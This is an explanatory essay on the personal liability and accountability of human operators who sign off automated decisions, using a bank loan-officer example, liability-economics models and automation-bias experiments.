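# Personal responsibility of operators for automated decisions

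## What personal exposure is and who can bear it

Personal responsibility for automated decisions means that a particular person, not only their organisation, could lose money, a professional licence, a job or their reputation when software gets a decision wrong. Lawyers, doctors, bank executives and recruiters already face versions of it. People who want more of it usually argue that someone with something to lose will check the software's work. Critics doubt that the checking happens or that it catches many errors, and some think the main effect is to provide someone to blame.

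Suppose a customer applies to a bank to borrow £15,000. The bank's credit model is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person or case. It puts the chance of default at 9 per cent. The bank's cut-off is 6 per cent, so the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to decline. The officer can accept it or override it with a written reason, and has perhaps forty such files to get through that day. The model wrongly treats a short credit history as a bad one. The customer, who moved to the country two years ago, has a short history but a good salary, and the officer signs the refusal.

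The officer here is the operator, the person who deploys, supervises or signs off the system's outputs. The officer controlled one override. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It bought the model, set the cut-off and decided how many files an officer handles in a day. The developer is the company that built the model. It chose the training data and so produced the flaw. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and deployer.

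If the customer sues, she will probably sue the bank. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* describes a similar case against Air Canada in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible. No employee had to pay. Personal exposure is the loss that an individual, rather than the organisation, can suffer because of a system's output. A deployer's loss becomes personal exposure only if someone passes it on to an individual, for instance by firing the person who signed.

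### The forms exposure takes

The times below are rough, and they vary by country and profession.

| Form | What triggers it | Who imposes it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | A harmed person sues the individual and proves a breach of duty | A civil court, or the parties through a settlement | Usually years |
| Criminal penalty | A prosecutor proves an offence, most often one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A criminal court | Usually years |
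| Licence discipline | A complaint or referral alleges misconduct or incompetence | A professional body or licensing board | Months to years, though an interim suspension can come sooner |
| Fine | The individual breaches a rule that binds them personally | A regulator, or a judge for conduct in court | Weeks from a judge, often years from a regulator |
| Clawed-back pay | Misconduct, a large loss or an accounting error comes to light after the employer has paid a bonus | The employer, sometimes because a regulator requires it | Any time within a window of several years |
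| Dismissal | The employer loses confidence in the person, with or without proof of fault | The employer | Days to months |
| Reputation | Clients, colleagues or the public connect the error with a name | Nobody in particular | Hours to days once the error is public |

Most of this is remote for the loan officer. Prosecutors have no interest in an honest mistake on a £15,000 loan, and in many countries a loan officer holds no licence to lose. The officer can still lose a bonus, a job or a good reference. These losses come fastest and with the least procedure, so they may matter more in practice than the court cases that dominate legal writing on the subject.

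Senior staff seem to expect the same. In May 2026 the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,001 American IT executives about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in a company's software with little supervision. Three in four thought IT leadership would be held responsible if an agent broke policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who would blame the supplier. Nearly a quarter said their company would expect them to resign or step aside after a serious public incident, according to UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026). Six in ten also agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. The findings on blame and resignation are expectations rather than records of what happened, and the survey was paid for by Workato, which sells software for controlling agents and so has an interest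 in alarming results.

Indemnity and limited personal wealth weaken financial exposure in particular. An indemnity is a promise by a firm or insurer to pay what an individual owes for a liability. If the bank indemnifies the officer, a damages award still takes up the officer's time and causes worry, but the officer pays little of it. Individuals are also often judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay for the full harm they cause, and the unpaid part does not deter them. An officer with £30,000 in savings has about the same amount to lose whether the harm comes to £50,000 or £5 million.

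The loss of a licence is harder to insure against, and it follows the person to the next employer. But the licence-holder often does not choose the tool. A 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute report found that 29 per cent of professionals lacked access to AI tools that met the standards of their professional duties, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

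### What the exposed person has to answer for

Under fault-based liability, a person pays for harm only if they fell short of a standard of care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. A loan officer who read the whole file and made a defensible decision can therefore answer a fault-based claim but not a strict liability claim.

Individuals mostly face fault-based rules. For example, after a breach in the area a senior manager runs, British financial regulators judge the manager by whether they took "reasonable steps". Strict liability falls mostly on organisations, such as the makers of defective products, but there are exceptions. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 made listed companies recover excess bonuses from executives after an accounting restatement, whether or not the executives had done anything wrong.

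Psychologists also distinguish outcome accountability, which is having to answer for how a decision turned out, from process accountability, which is having to answer for how one reached it. The bank holds its officers accountable for outcomes if it reviews them by their default rates, and for process if it asks them to record which documents they read and why they agreed with the score.

In lending, outcomes are an incomplete test of an officer's decisions because the bank sees only what happens to the loans it grants. A bad loan eventually defaults and appears in the officer's record. A good customer whom the officer wrongly refused goes elsewhere, and the bank never sees her repay. An officer who answers only for visible outcomes therefore has a motive to refuse doubtful cases. This is defensive practice, which means choosing what protects the decision-maker over what serves the person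 affected. Process accountability avoids this bias, but officers may learn to write good notes about checks they barely made.

The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A negligence claim examines the officer's process, but it normally starts only after harm. An officer who rubber-stamps four hundred scores therefore does not normally have to answer for it in court if no one happens to be harmed.

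### In the loop, on the loop

How much the officer could have done depends on the role the bank gave them. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors decisions, which go ahead unless the human intervenes. The loan officer is in the loop, but would be on the loop if the bank let the model refuse applicants automatically and asked the officer to look through a sample every Friday.

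These definitions are stricter than those most companies use. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that a typical definition requires only human input "at some level", which they consider close to meaningless. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor informs a controller, the controller moves a machine and the sensor reads the result. A person supervising a remote robot is part of such a loop. They argue that a credit decision has no equivalent feedback path, and that the metaphor hides important details about what the reviewer can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything.

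They also point to a legal motive for the vagueness. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a person, even a nominal one, can remove a decision from those protections. The vagueness also affects personal exposure, because an employer can equally blame two officers who both count as "in the loop", even if one has the customer's payslips on the screen and the other has only a score and a button.

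On-the-loop arrangements have a different weakness: harm continues while nobody is watching. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an unnamed American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. The employee was more of an operator than the loan officer, having written the faulty instructions as well as supervised the result, so the case for personal blame is stronger.

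Even a well-placed reviewer may rely on a system's output instead of checking for themselves. This tendency, called automation bias, produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output despite contradicting evidence, as the loan officer did if the payslips were in the file. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the model passes an application with a forged payslip and the officer never opens the attachment.

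Self-reports suggest that people check AI outputs inconsistently. In a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI, 29 per cent said they verified AI outputs "most of the time", 31 per cent checked only occasionally, and 36 per cent cross-checked with a different AI tool, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Occasional checking can be reasonable rather than biased, because checking everything wastes time if a tool is nearly always right and its errors do little harm.

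### Three positions on personal exposure

The best-known argument for personal exposure is called "skin in the game". Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions may harm others should have to face some damage too. They worry mainly about rare, severe losses, and Moersch (2014), in *The Skin in the Game Heuristic for Protection against Tail Events*, summarises the rule as meant to keep people from hiding such risks or transferring them to others. For example, a developer can sell a credit model that works in ordinary years and fails in a recession, after the developer has collected its fee. Exposure gives such people a reason to take care, and it eventually removes those who take bad risks. Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient". They argue from a model and from moral philosophy,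 not from data on people who supervise software. Their rule would apply to the developer's executives as much as to the loan officer, who is nearest the error.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from the history of accidents in automated systems. At the bank, a refused customer might complain, and an internal review might find that the officer had an override and did not use it. The bank would then discipline the officer but leave the model and the cut-off unchanged. On this view, misplaced exposure can do harm, because a bank that has blamed the officer has less reason to examine the model.

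In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the evidence does not support the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, oversight rules therefore let agencies adopt flawed systems and "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under the same rule, the bank would have to show that officers with forty files a day do catch bad scores. But institutions can also write justifications as a formality, especially if no individual in them has anything to lose.

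The positions conflict less than they appear to. One could accept Elish's complaint and conclude that the bank should make the executive who approved the model bear the personal exposure. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* says something close to this: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The disagreement is over whether firms will shift exposure up to the people with control, and whether anyone would take Green's institutional duties seriously without personal exposure.

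### Whom managers would hold responsible

Business leaders disagree about who should answer when an AI system makes a consequential error. Wharton and GBK Collective's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), titled *The Adaptive Advantage*, surveyed 1,416 American business leaders and employees, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). More than 1,000 leaders, from managers to founders, answered the question about responsibility. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

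Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, said that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often reply that they had never thought about it. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that in the same survey, 48 per cent of managers let AI do the work but required human approval first, 35 per cent used it for drafts or suggestions, and 17 per cent let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. About five in six managers therefore have a human make or approve the decision, but only one in four would look first to the user when it goes wrong.

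The wording of such questions matters a good deal. ITPro reports that in the British GWI survey, which offered "shared" as an answer, 34 per cent chose it, 23 per cent chose the organisation, 22 per cent the AI provider and 20 per cent the employee. The provider's share is about double the American figure, and the different answer options may explain much of that gap. A Conference Board survey of 775 international leaders also found confusion, with 37 per cent saying that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear, according to Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*. These are opinions about who ought to answer for a decision or who owns it, not records of who lost money or a job. But a loan officer who cannot tell in advance whether the blame will fall on them, their manager or the risk team has less reason to check than is assumed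 in the argument for exposure.

### Four questions for the evidence

Personal exposure makes the bank's lending safer only if several conditions all hold, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is there a reason to check? The officer must face a loss that is large, likely and close enough to outweigh the time that checking takes.

2. Does exposure change attention? A worried officer might read the payslips, or might only write longer notes and refuse more people.

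3. Can the exposed person catch the errors? With forty files a day and a score that comes without reasons, even a careful officer may not be able to tell a bad refusal from a good one.

4. Does blame land on those with control? The officer can override one decision, but only the bank and the developer can fix the model.

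## How exposure changes the incentive to check

A check costs the operator time today, in return for a smaller chance of a loss later. An operator who considers only their own losses will check an output when

k < e × m × λ × B

Here k is the cost of the check, e is the system's error rate, and m is the chance that a check finds an error. λ is the chance that someone traces the resulting loss to the operator, and B is what the operator then has to pay. Society gains from the check when

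k < e × m × H

where H is the harm that the error does. The two conditions differ only in that the operator counts λ × B where society counts H.

The social condition resembles the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times its severity. The JOLT Digest applies the formula to people who oversee AI, and warns that AI systems fail "probabilistically, opaquely, and often at scale". That makes e hard for both the operator and a court to estimate.

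Suppose a loan officer at an American bank reviews small-business applications. In this invented example, the credit model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and a wrong decision does $40,000 of harm. A check takes $15 worth of time and finds half of the errors, so it is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $400 to society. If officers have a 5 per cent chance of having to answer for a loss, a check is worth $20 to an officer who could pay the full $40,000, so that officer checks. An officer who can pay only $10,000 skips the check because it is worth $5 to them, less than the $15 of time it takes.

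| Error rate | Value of a check to society | Value to an officer who can pay $40,000 | Value to an officer who can pay $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 | $20 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $20 | $1 | $0.25 |

In the lower row, the developer has improved the model to an error rate of 0.1 per cent. A $15 check still brings society $20, but even the richer officer has stopped checking. Checking benefits society at any error rate above 0.075 per cent, but it benefits the richer officer only above 1.5 per cent and the poorer one only above 6 per cent. A self-interested operator will therefore not check a wide range of fairly good systems that are worth checking.

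Larger penalties are an awkward way to close this gap. At the 0.1 per cent error rate, with λ still at 5 per cent, the officer would have to face a loss of $600,000 for a check to be worth $15. Raising λ, for example by auditing a sample of signed files, looks more promising. The richer officer would check if the bank traced 75 per cent of losses, though the poorer officer would not check even if it traced all of them.

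The rule also assumes that the officer knows the error rate. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models an operator who may overestimate an algorithm's accuracy. If the richer officer believes the error rate is 1 per cent when it is 2 per cent, the check seems to be worth $10 and they skip it. The bank also partly determines the cost of checking, k. An officer with a quota of forty files a day may fear missing the quota more than a lawsuit, which would put their private cost of checking above $15.

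*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) provides some experimental support for the basic logic. Commercial bank loan officers in an emerging market assessed small-business loans under different pay schemes, some based on the number of loans made and others on how the loans performed. Strong performance incentives led officers to put more effort into screening and to make more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the pay came later or the officers' liability was limited, as one would expect if both reduce the B that an officer has in mind. But these officers were judging applications, not reviewing a model's scores, and performance pay includes rewards as well as penalties. The experiment is therefore better evidence that having money at stake increases effort than it is for any claim about lawsuits.

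### When the operator cannot pay

The poorer officer is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care people take to make an accident less likely. In the model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability. People above some level of wealth do take care, and they take more care the more they own.

Negligence rules give a stronger incentive to check than strict liability, because proper care removes liability entirely rather than only making it less likely. In the loan example, with a 2 per cent error rate, an officer under strict liability needs at least $30,000 at stake before checking is worthwhile, because checking saves the officer only the cost of the errors it finds. If officers who check are never liable, $15,000 is enough, because checking also protects them against errors it misses. This advantage depends on a court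 being able to tell whether the officer really checked, and it shrinks if the court excuses officers who skipped a check that would have missed the error anyway.

Limited assets also affect whether people use a risky system at all. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. A small lender could adopt an untested credit model for the same reason. One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who engages in the activity, but Shavell (2005) notes that this shuts out some people who could have paid for the average harm they cause, though not for the worst case.

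In theory, being unable to pay damages in full can lead people to take too much care as well as too little. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that under strict liability some risk-averse people who could not pay in full will spend more on care than some people who could. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, excessive care is possible when precautions make an accident less likely, but not when they only make it less severe. Checking a loan file mostly makes errors less likely, so a frightened officer with small savings might check too much.

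Savings are also a poor measure of what most employees have at stake. If the officer would lose a job worth $60,000 to them, a check at the 2 per cent error rate is worth $30, which is enough to justify making the check. This is probably the best argument for putting individuals' careers at risk instead of making them liable for damages. A lost career is harder to indemnify than a court award. Shavell makes a similar point about criminal penalties: the fear of prison can influence people who have too few assets for financial penalties to deter them, though prison is expensive for society to impose.

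### Rare and very large losses

Taleb and Sandis support their case for skin in the game with a model in which an agent takes a share of the profits in each good period, pays nothing in a bad one, and carries on until the first bad period. If F is the chance of a good period and G is the average profit in one, the agent's expected pay is roughly proportional to

G × F / (1 − F)

The size of the eventual loss does not appear in this expression. The agent therefore gains from making failures rarer, even if each failure becomes far more damaging. A run of good years also makes the agent look skilled, so the firm may give them more money to risk.

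Suppose a bank executive is choosing between two credit models. The ordinary model earns $10 million in nine years out of ten and loses $20 million in the other, for an average gain of $7 million a year. The fragile model earns $11 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $2 billion in the other, for an average loss of about $9 million a year. An executive who receives 1 per cent of each year's profit and bears none of the losses will choose the fragile model, because they expect $108,900 a year from it and only $90,000 from the ordinary one.

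An executive who had to bear the bank's losses in full would choose the ordinary model, but nobody in that position has $2 billion. Suppose the executive forfeits everything they own, say $500,000, after any bad year. Their expected income is then $40,000 from the ordinary model and $103,900 from the fragile one. This exposure makes the fragile model relatively more attractive than it was before. The executive loses the same $500,000 whether the bank loses $20 million or $2 billion, so they care how often losses happen but not how large they are.

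Taleb and Sandis could reply that exposure still removes bad risk-takers in the end, but it does so slowly when disasters are rare. An executive who uses the fragile model for thirty years has about a 74 per cent chance of retiring before the bad year comes. Taleb and Sandis concede that chief executives who overinvest in their own companies out of overconfidence can take more risk because of their exposure. Where nobody can enforce skin in the game, they recommend changing the system so that errors do less damage. A bank could do this by limiting how many loans any one model decides.

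Taleb and Sandis's point about information is harder to answer. They admire a rule in Hammurabi's code that put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows where he cut corners, and he can hide the weakness in the foundations, where an inspector is unlikely to find it. With a credit model, the developer is in the builder's position and knows much more about the training data and the tests than the loan officer does.

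### Operator or developer

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study how to divide liability when the developer has this kind of hidden knowledge. A hallucination is an output that sounds plausible but rests on false information. Their model has two players, a developer who sells an AI system and an operator who may use it to choose between a safe activity and a risky one. The safe activity pays nothing and harms nobody. The risky activity pays the operator V, but with probability q conditions are bad, and it then does harm H to third parties and costs the operator d in reputation or conscience. Events happen in this order:

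1. Nature determines whether conditions are good or bad, and neither player sees the result.
2. The developer sets a price and decides how much to spend on making the system more reliable than the baseline technology. The operator sees the price but not the spending.
3. The operator decides whether to buy the system. If they buy it, they receive a recommendation and can pay k to check it. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.
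4. The operator chooses an activity, and the players receive their payoffs.

A reliable system always gives the right recommendation, while an unreliable one is right half the time by luck. The operator therefore cannot learn much about the system from one good result.

A liable operator checks exactly when society would want them to. They receive the benefit of the risky activity and bear the harm, the damage to their reputation and the cost of checking, so they take every cost and benefit of the decision into account. In the earlier rule, this is the case where λ is 1 and B equals H.

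One of De Chiara and colleagues' illustrations uses V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With these values, a liable operator checks favourable recommendations when the chance that the system is reliable is between about 14 and 89 per cent. Below that range they choose the safe activity whatever the system recommends, and above it they follow the recommendation without checking.

If the developer is liable instead, the operator in this example never checks. The risky activity yields 4, and the operator's expected reputational loss is at most 1.2, so they would go ahead even if the recommendation were worthless and have no use for a check.

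Proposition 1 shows that developer liability can have effects other than carelessness when the operator's reputation matters enough. If checking takes little effort and is effective, the operator may use and check a system that a liable operator would find too unreliable to use at all, which results in more checking than is efficient. If checking is less effective, the operator may foresee that they will not bother to check and choose the safe activity to protect their reputation, even where using the system with a check would be better.

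A serious drawback of operator liability is that the developer has no reason to spend anything on reliability, so reliability stays at the baseline. The developer pays no damages, and it cannot charge more for extra spending that the operator cannot see. A liable developer invests because each improvement reduces the damages it expects to pay. In the illustration, raising reliability by one percentage point saves a liable developer about 0.03 in expected damages if the operator does not check, but only 0.006 if the operator does, because checks catch most of the hallucinations that would otherwise lead to damages.

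Proposition 2 compares the two rules by the combined profits of operator and developer, which also measure social welfare if damages fully compensate the victims. Operator liability can be better only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost, and only when the baseline technology is moderately reliable. If the operator would not check even when liable, operator liability loses the developer's investment without adding any checks. Developer liability is always better when the technology is sufficiently reliable. With the numbers above and the cost function in the same illustration, it becomes better at a baseline reliability of roughly 65 per cent. A liable operator would still check at that point, but the developer's investment is worth more than the checks.

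Proposition 3 gives several reasons for caution about increasing personal exposure. Under developer liability, a larger reputational loss for the operator can make the system less accurate. An operator who fears that loss will not follow the system unless it is very reliable, and the developer may decide that meeting that standard is not worthwhile and invest nothing. Better checking can also reduce accuracy below the efficient level, because the developer relies on the operator to catch mistakes. Even a better baseline technology can reduce combined profits by leading operators to stop checking too early.

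De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the operator checked and the operator is liable if they did not. This gives operators a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, because checking also shields them from liability. Under Proposition 4, when courts can verify that a check took place, pure operator liability can beat the alternatives only if four conditions all hold: checking is worthwhile, the baseline technology is moderately reliable, the operator has only minor reputational concerns, and courts cannot verify what the check found. The last condition may be common in practice, since a log can record that an officer opened a file for three minutes without recording whether the officer noticed a problem.

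The case against operator liability depends heavily on the assumption that the developer's investment is secret. If buyers could see how accurate the system was, they would pay more for a better one, and operator liability would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment. This suggests that independent testing of AI systems would strengthen the case for holding operators responsible. In a March 2026 revision, De Chiara and colleagues recast the operator as an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, and report the same main results.

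These results are theoretical, and two of their assumptions fit a loan officer badly. They assume that both players can pay for any harm in full, which few employees can do. They also assume that the safe activity harms nobody, but a good applicant may lose a business if the bank refuses the loan.

### Answering for only one kind of error

Suppose a good business loan creates $5,000 of value for the bank and the borrower together, and a bad one destroys $45,000. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of default is below 10 per cent. Now suppose the loan officer earns a $20 bonus for each loan that is repaid, loses $980 when one defaults, and neither gains nor loses from a refusal. The officer will approve only applicants whose chance of default is below 2 per cent. A loan to an applicant with a 5 per cent chance of default would create $2,500 of value on average but cost the officer an average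 of $30, so the officer refuses it.

Even a well-informed officer who makes no mistakes can practise defensively, refusing loans that should be approved to avoid being penalized for defaults. A larger penalty for defaults makes this worse, and the bank cannot easily offset it by penalizing wrongful refusals because it seldom finds out about them.

One-sided exposure also affects which outputs the officer checks. In the checking rule, λ has a different value for each type of error. It might be 50 per cent for a wrongful approval, since a default leaves a record with the officer's name on it, and close to zero for a wrongful refusal. An officer with these incentives will look for forged payslips in the applications that the model approves and accept its refusals without reading them. In the opening example of the customer with a short credit history, the model's flaw produced wrongful refusals,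 so more exposure for defaults would not have given that officer any reason to find it.

*Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) models loan officers who have a reason to lend but may be penalized for loans that go bad. The model predicts that new firms will struggle to get credit, and that officers will "evergreen" loans if the penalty does not grow in proportion to the amount in default. Evergreening means lending more to a failed borrower to keep the default off the books. It resembles the executive's choice of the fragile credit model, because a person who already faces the maximum penalty is not punished more for a larger loss.

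An early study by the same three economists examined lending at a well-run Indian public-sector bank, where officials could investigate staff over suspicious loans. According to a 2003 column in Business Standard, a branch's lending fell by 3 to 5 per cent after such "vigilance activity" and stayed lower for around two years. These figures are only a rough indication of the size of the effect, because the column described early results and was hostile to the investigations. Some of the loans that were not made may also have been bad ones.

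Exposure can distort effort even when it does not change which applicants the officer prefers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger incentive for a measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can therefore be better than performance pay, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output.

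Suppose an officer at the bank has time for sixteen careful checks a day and splits them evenly between approvals and refusals. The bank then starts cutting the officer's pay for defaults. The officer now spends all sixteen checks on approvals, and the default rate falls. The officer works just as hard as before, but nobody is checking the refusals. Counting written justifications instead would not help much, because writing them would take up some of the time for reading payslips.

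Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. The employer can weaken the incentive on the measured task, or it can assign the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. The bank could give a sample of refusals to a second reviewer whose pay does not depend on defaults. That reviewer would have less personal exposure than the loan officer and would probably find more of the wrongful refusals.

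## What experiments show about accountability and attention

The rule for when an operator will check an output assumes that people check more often when they have more to lose, and that they notice errors when they look. Psychologists began testing these assumptions in the 1990s with flight simulators. More recent experiments use image classifiers and chatbots.

### How much people miss

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simple flying task for a little over an hour. They steered with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

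The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Students still did better with the aid. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right about most events, including some that students without it missed. Accountability therefore has to make people catch the aid's mistakes without making them ignore its good advice.

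On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. But students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less responsible for a task they share. If it causes the errors, making one person answer for the result ought to reduce them. The correlations are only suggestive, though, because students who had followed the aid all along may have described it that way afterwards.

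### Imposed and felt accountability

In an early study, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared several kinds of accountability in flight simulations. Their main result, as summarised in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), was that people checked the automated aid more and made better decisions when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to answer only for their response speed or only for their steering did not help. Similarly, holding a loan officer to a daily quota of files may not make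 them read the payslips.

The same researchers also imposed accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance in a simulator. The researchers found afterwards that some pilots had an internal sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

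This result may mean that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, but the experimenters failed to produce the feeling. Or careful pilots may feel accountable whatever anyone tells them, in which case an airline would gain more by selecting and training such people than by threatening the others. The analysis cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign the feeling at random. Burdick and colleagues' result has the same weakness to the extent that it compares people by how accountable they felt.

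*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) provides better evidence for imposed accountability. Shah and Bliss asked 52 students to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the students they held accountable. However, an aid that is wrong four times in ten gives people plenty of chances to notice its faults, so the experiment is a weaker guide to a credit model that is wrong once in fifty files or once in a thousand.

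### Telling people that they are responsible

A deployer can most easily create accountability by telling staff that they must check the system and that the decision is theirs. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested the requirement to check on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. She told a third group that they must verify, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction.

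Neither the order to verify, nor the on-screen reminder, nor the presence of a second crew member significantly reduced errors of either kind. Students who had learned about the typical errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who only had orders to verify and 3.84 for those who could verify but had no orders to. The training did not reduce omission errors. These are plausibly harder to prevent because a student has to keep watching everything when the aid gives no prompt, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check.

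Kupfer and colleagues tested the second half, responsibility for the decision, in a hiring task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they chose five out of ten applicants using a dashboard that supposedly rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

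The experiment had a 3 × 2 design, which means that it crossed three sets of instructions with two versions of the display:

- A control group received basic information about the dashboard.
- An error-awareness group also read that similar systems make errors, and that it was essential to check the ratings.
- A responsibility group read instead that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

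Within each group, some participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

When asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, people given the responsibility message averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the control group. But according to the software's logs, their checking did not differ significantly from the control group's. In the first task, they visited an average of 10.5 pages of detailed applicant information, compared with 8.3 in the control group and 15.2 in the error-awareness group. Only the error-awareness group visited significantly more pages than the control group.

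Neither message significantly improved the decisions. On average, the responsibility group chose 4.16 of the five best applicants in the first task and 4.19 in the second, while the control group chose 4.10 and 4.46. The type of display did not significantly affect decision quality either. People who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, so checking probably helped somewhat, but telling people that they were responsible did not make them check much more.

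The experiment does not rule out an effect of responsibility. In the first task, the confidence interval for the difference in detailed pages visited runs from about four fewer to eight more for the responsibility group, and eight more would nearly double the control group's figure. The task was also easy enough that every group chose, on average, more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. Participants had nothing to lose, so the experiment tested a notice about responsibility, which is roughly what many employees get, rather than a threat to their jobs.

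The mismatch between what participants said and what they did is a problem for a bank that asks its officers to certify that they checked each file. The pilots, similarly, often "remembered" seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Someone who explains a decision afterward may honestly describe a check that never took place.

### Process, outcome and audience

These results may be mixed because the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for and to whom. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock made this argument in a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, but do not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience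 is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, values accuracy, and cares more about how people reach a decision than about the result.

People who must explain a decision to an audience whose views they know tend to move towards those views, because agreement is easiest to justify. People who learn that they must explain a decision only after they have committed to it tend to look for arguments in its favour. For example, a loan officer who receives a complaint about a refusal they have already signed has a strong reason to think hard about the file, but mainly about how to defend the refusal.

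Kupfer and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1990s, by Doney and Armstrong and by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. They offer this as one explanation for their own result, but it does not fit very well, because they had told the responsibility group to expect questions about their reasoning, which is closer to process accountability. They also suggest that even the control group may have felt responsible, since people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, and this seems more plausible.

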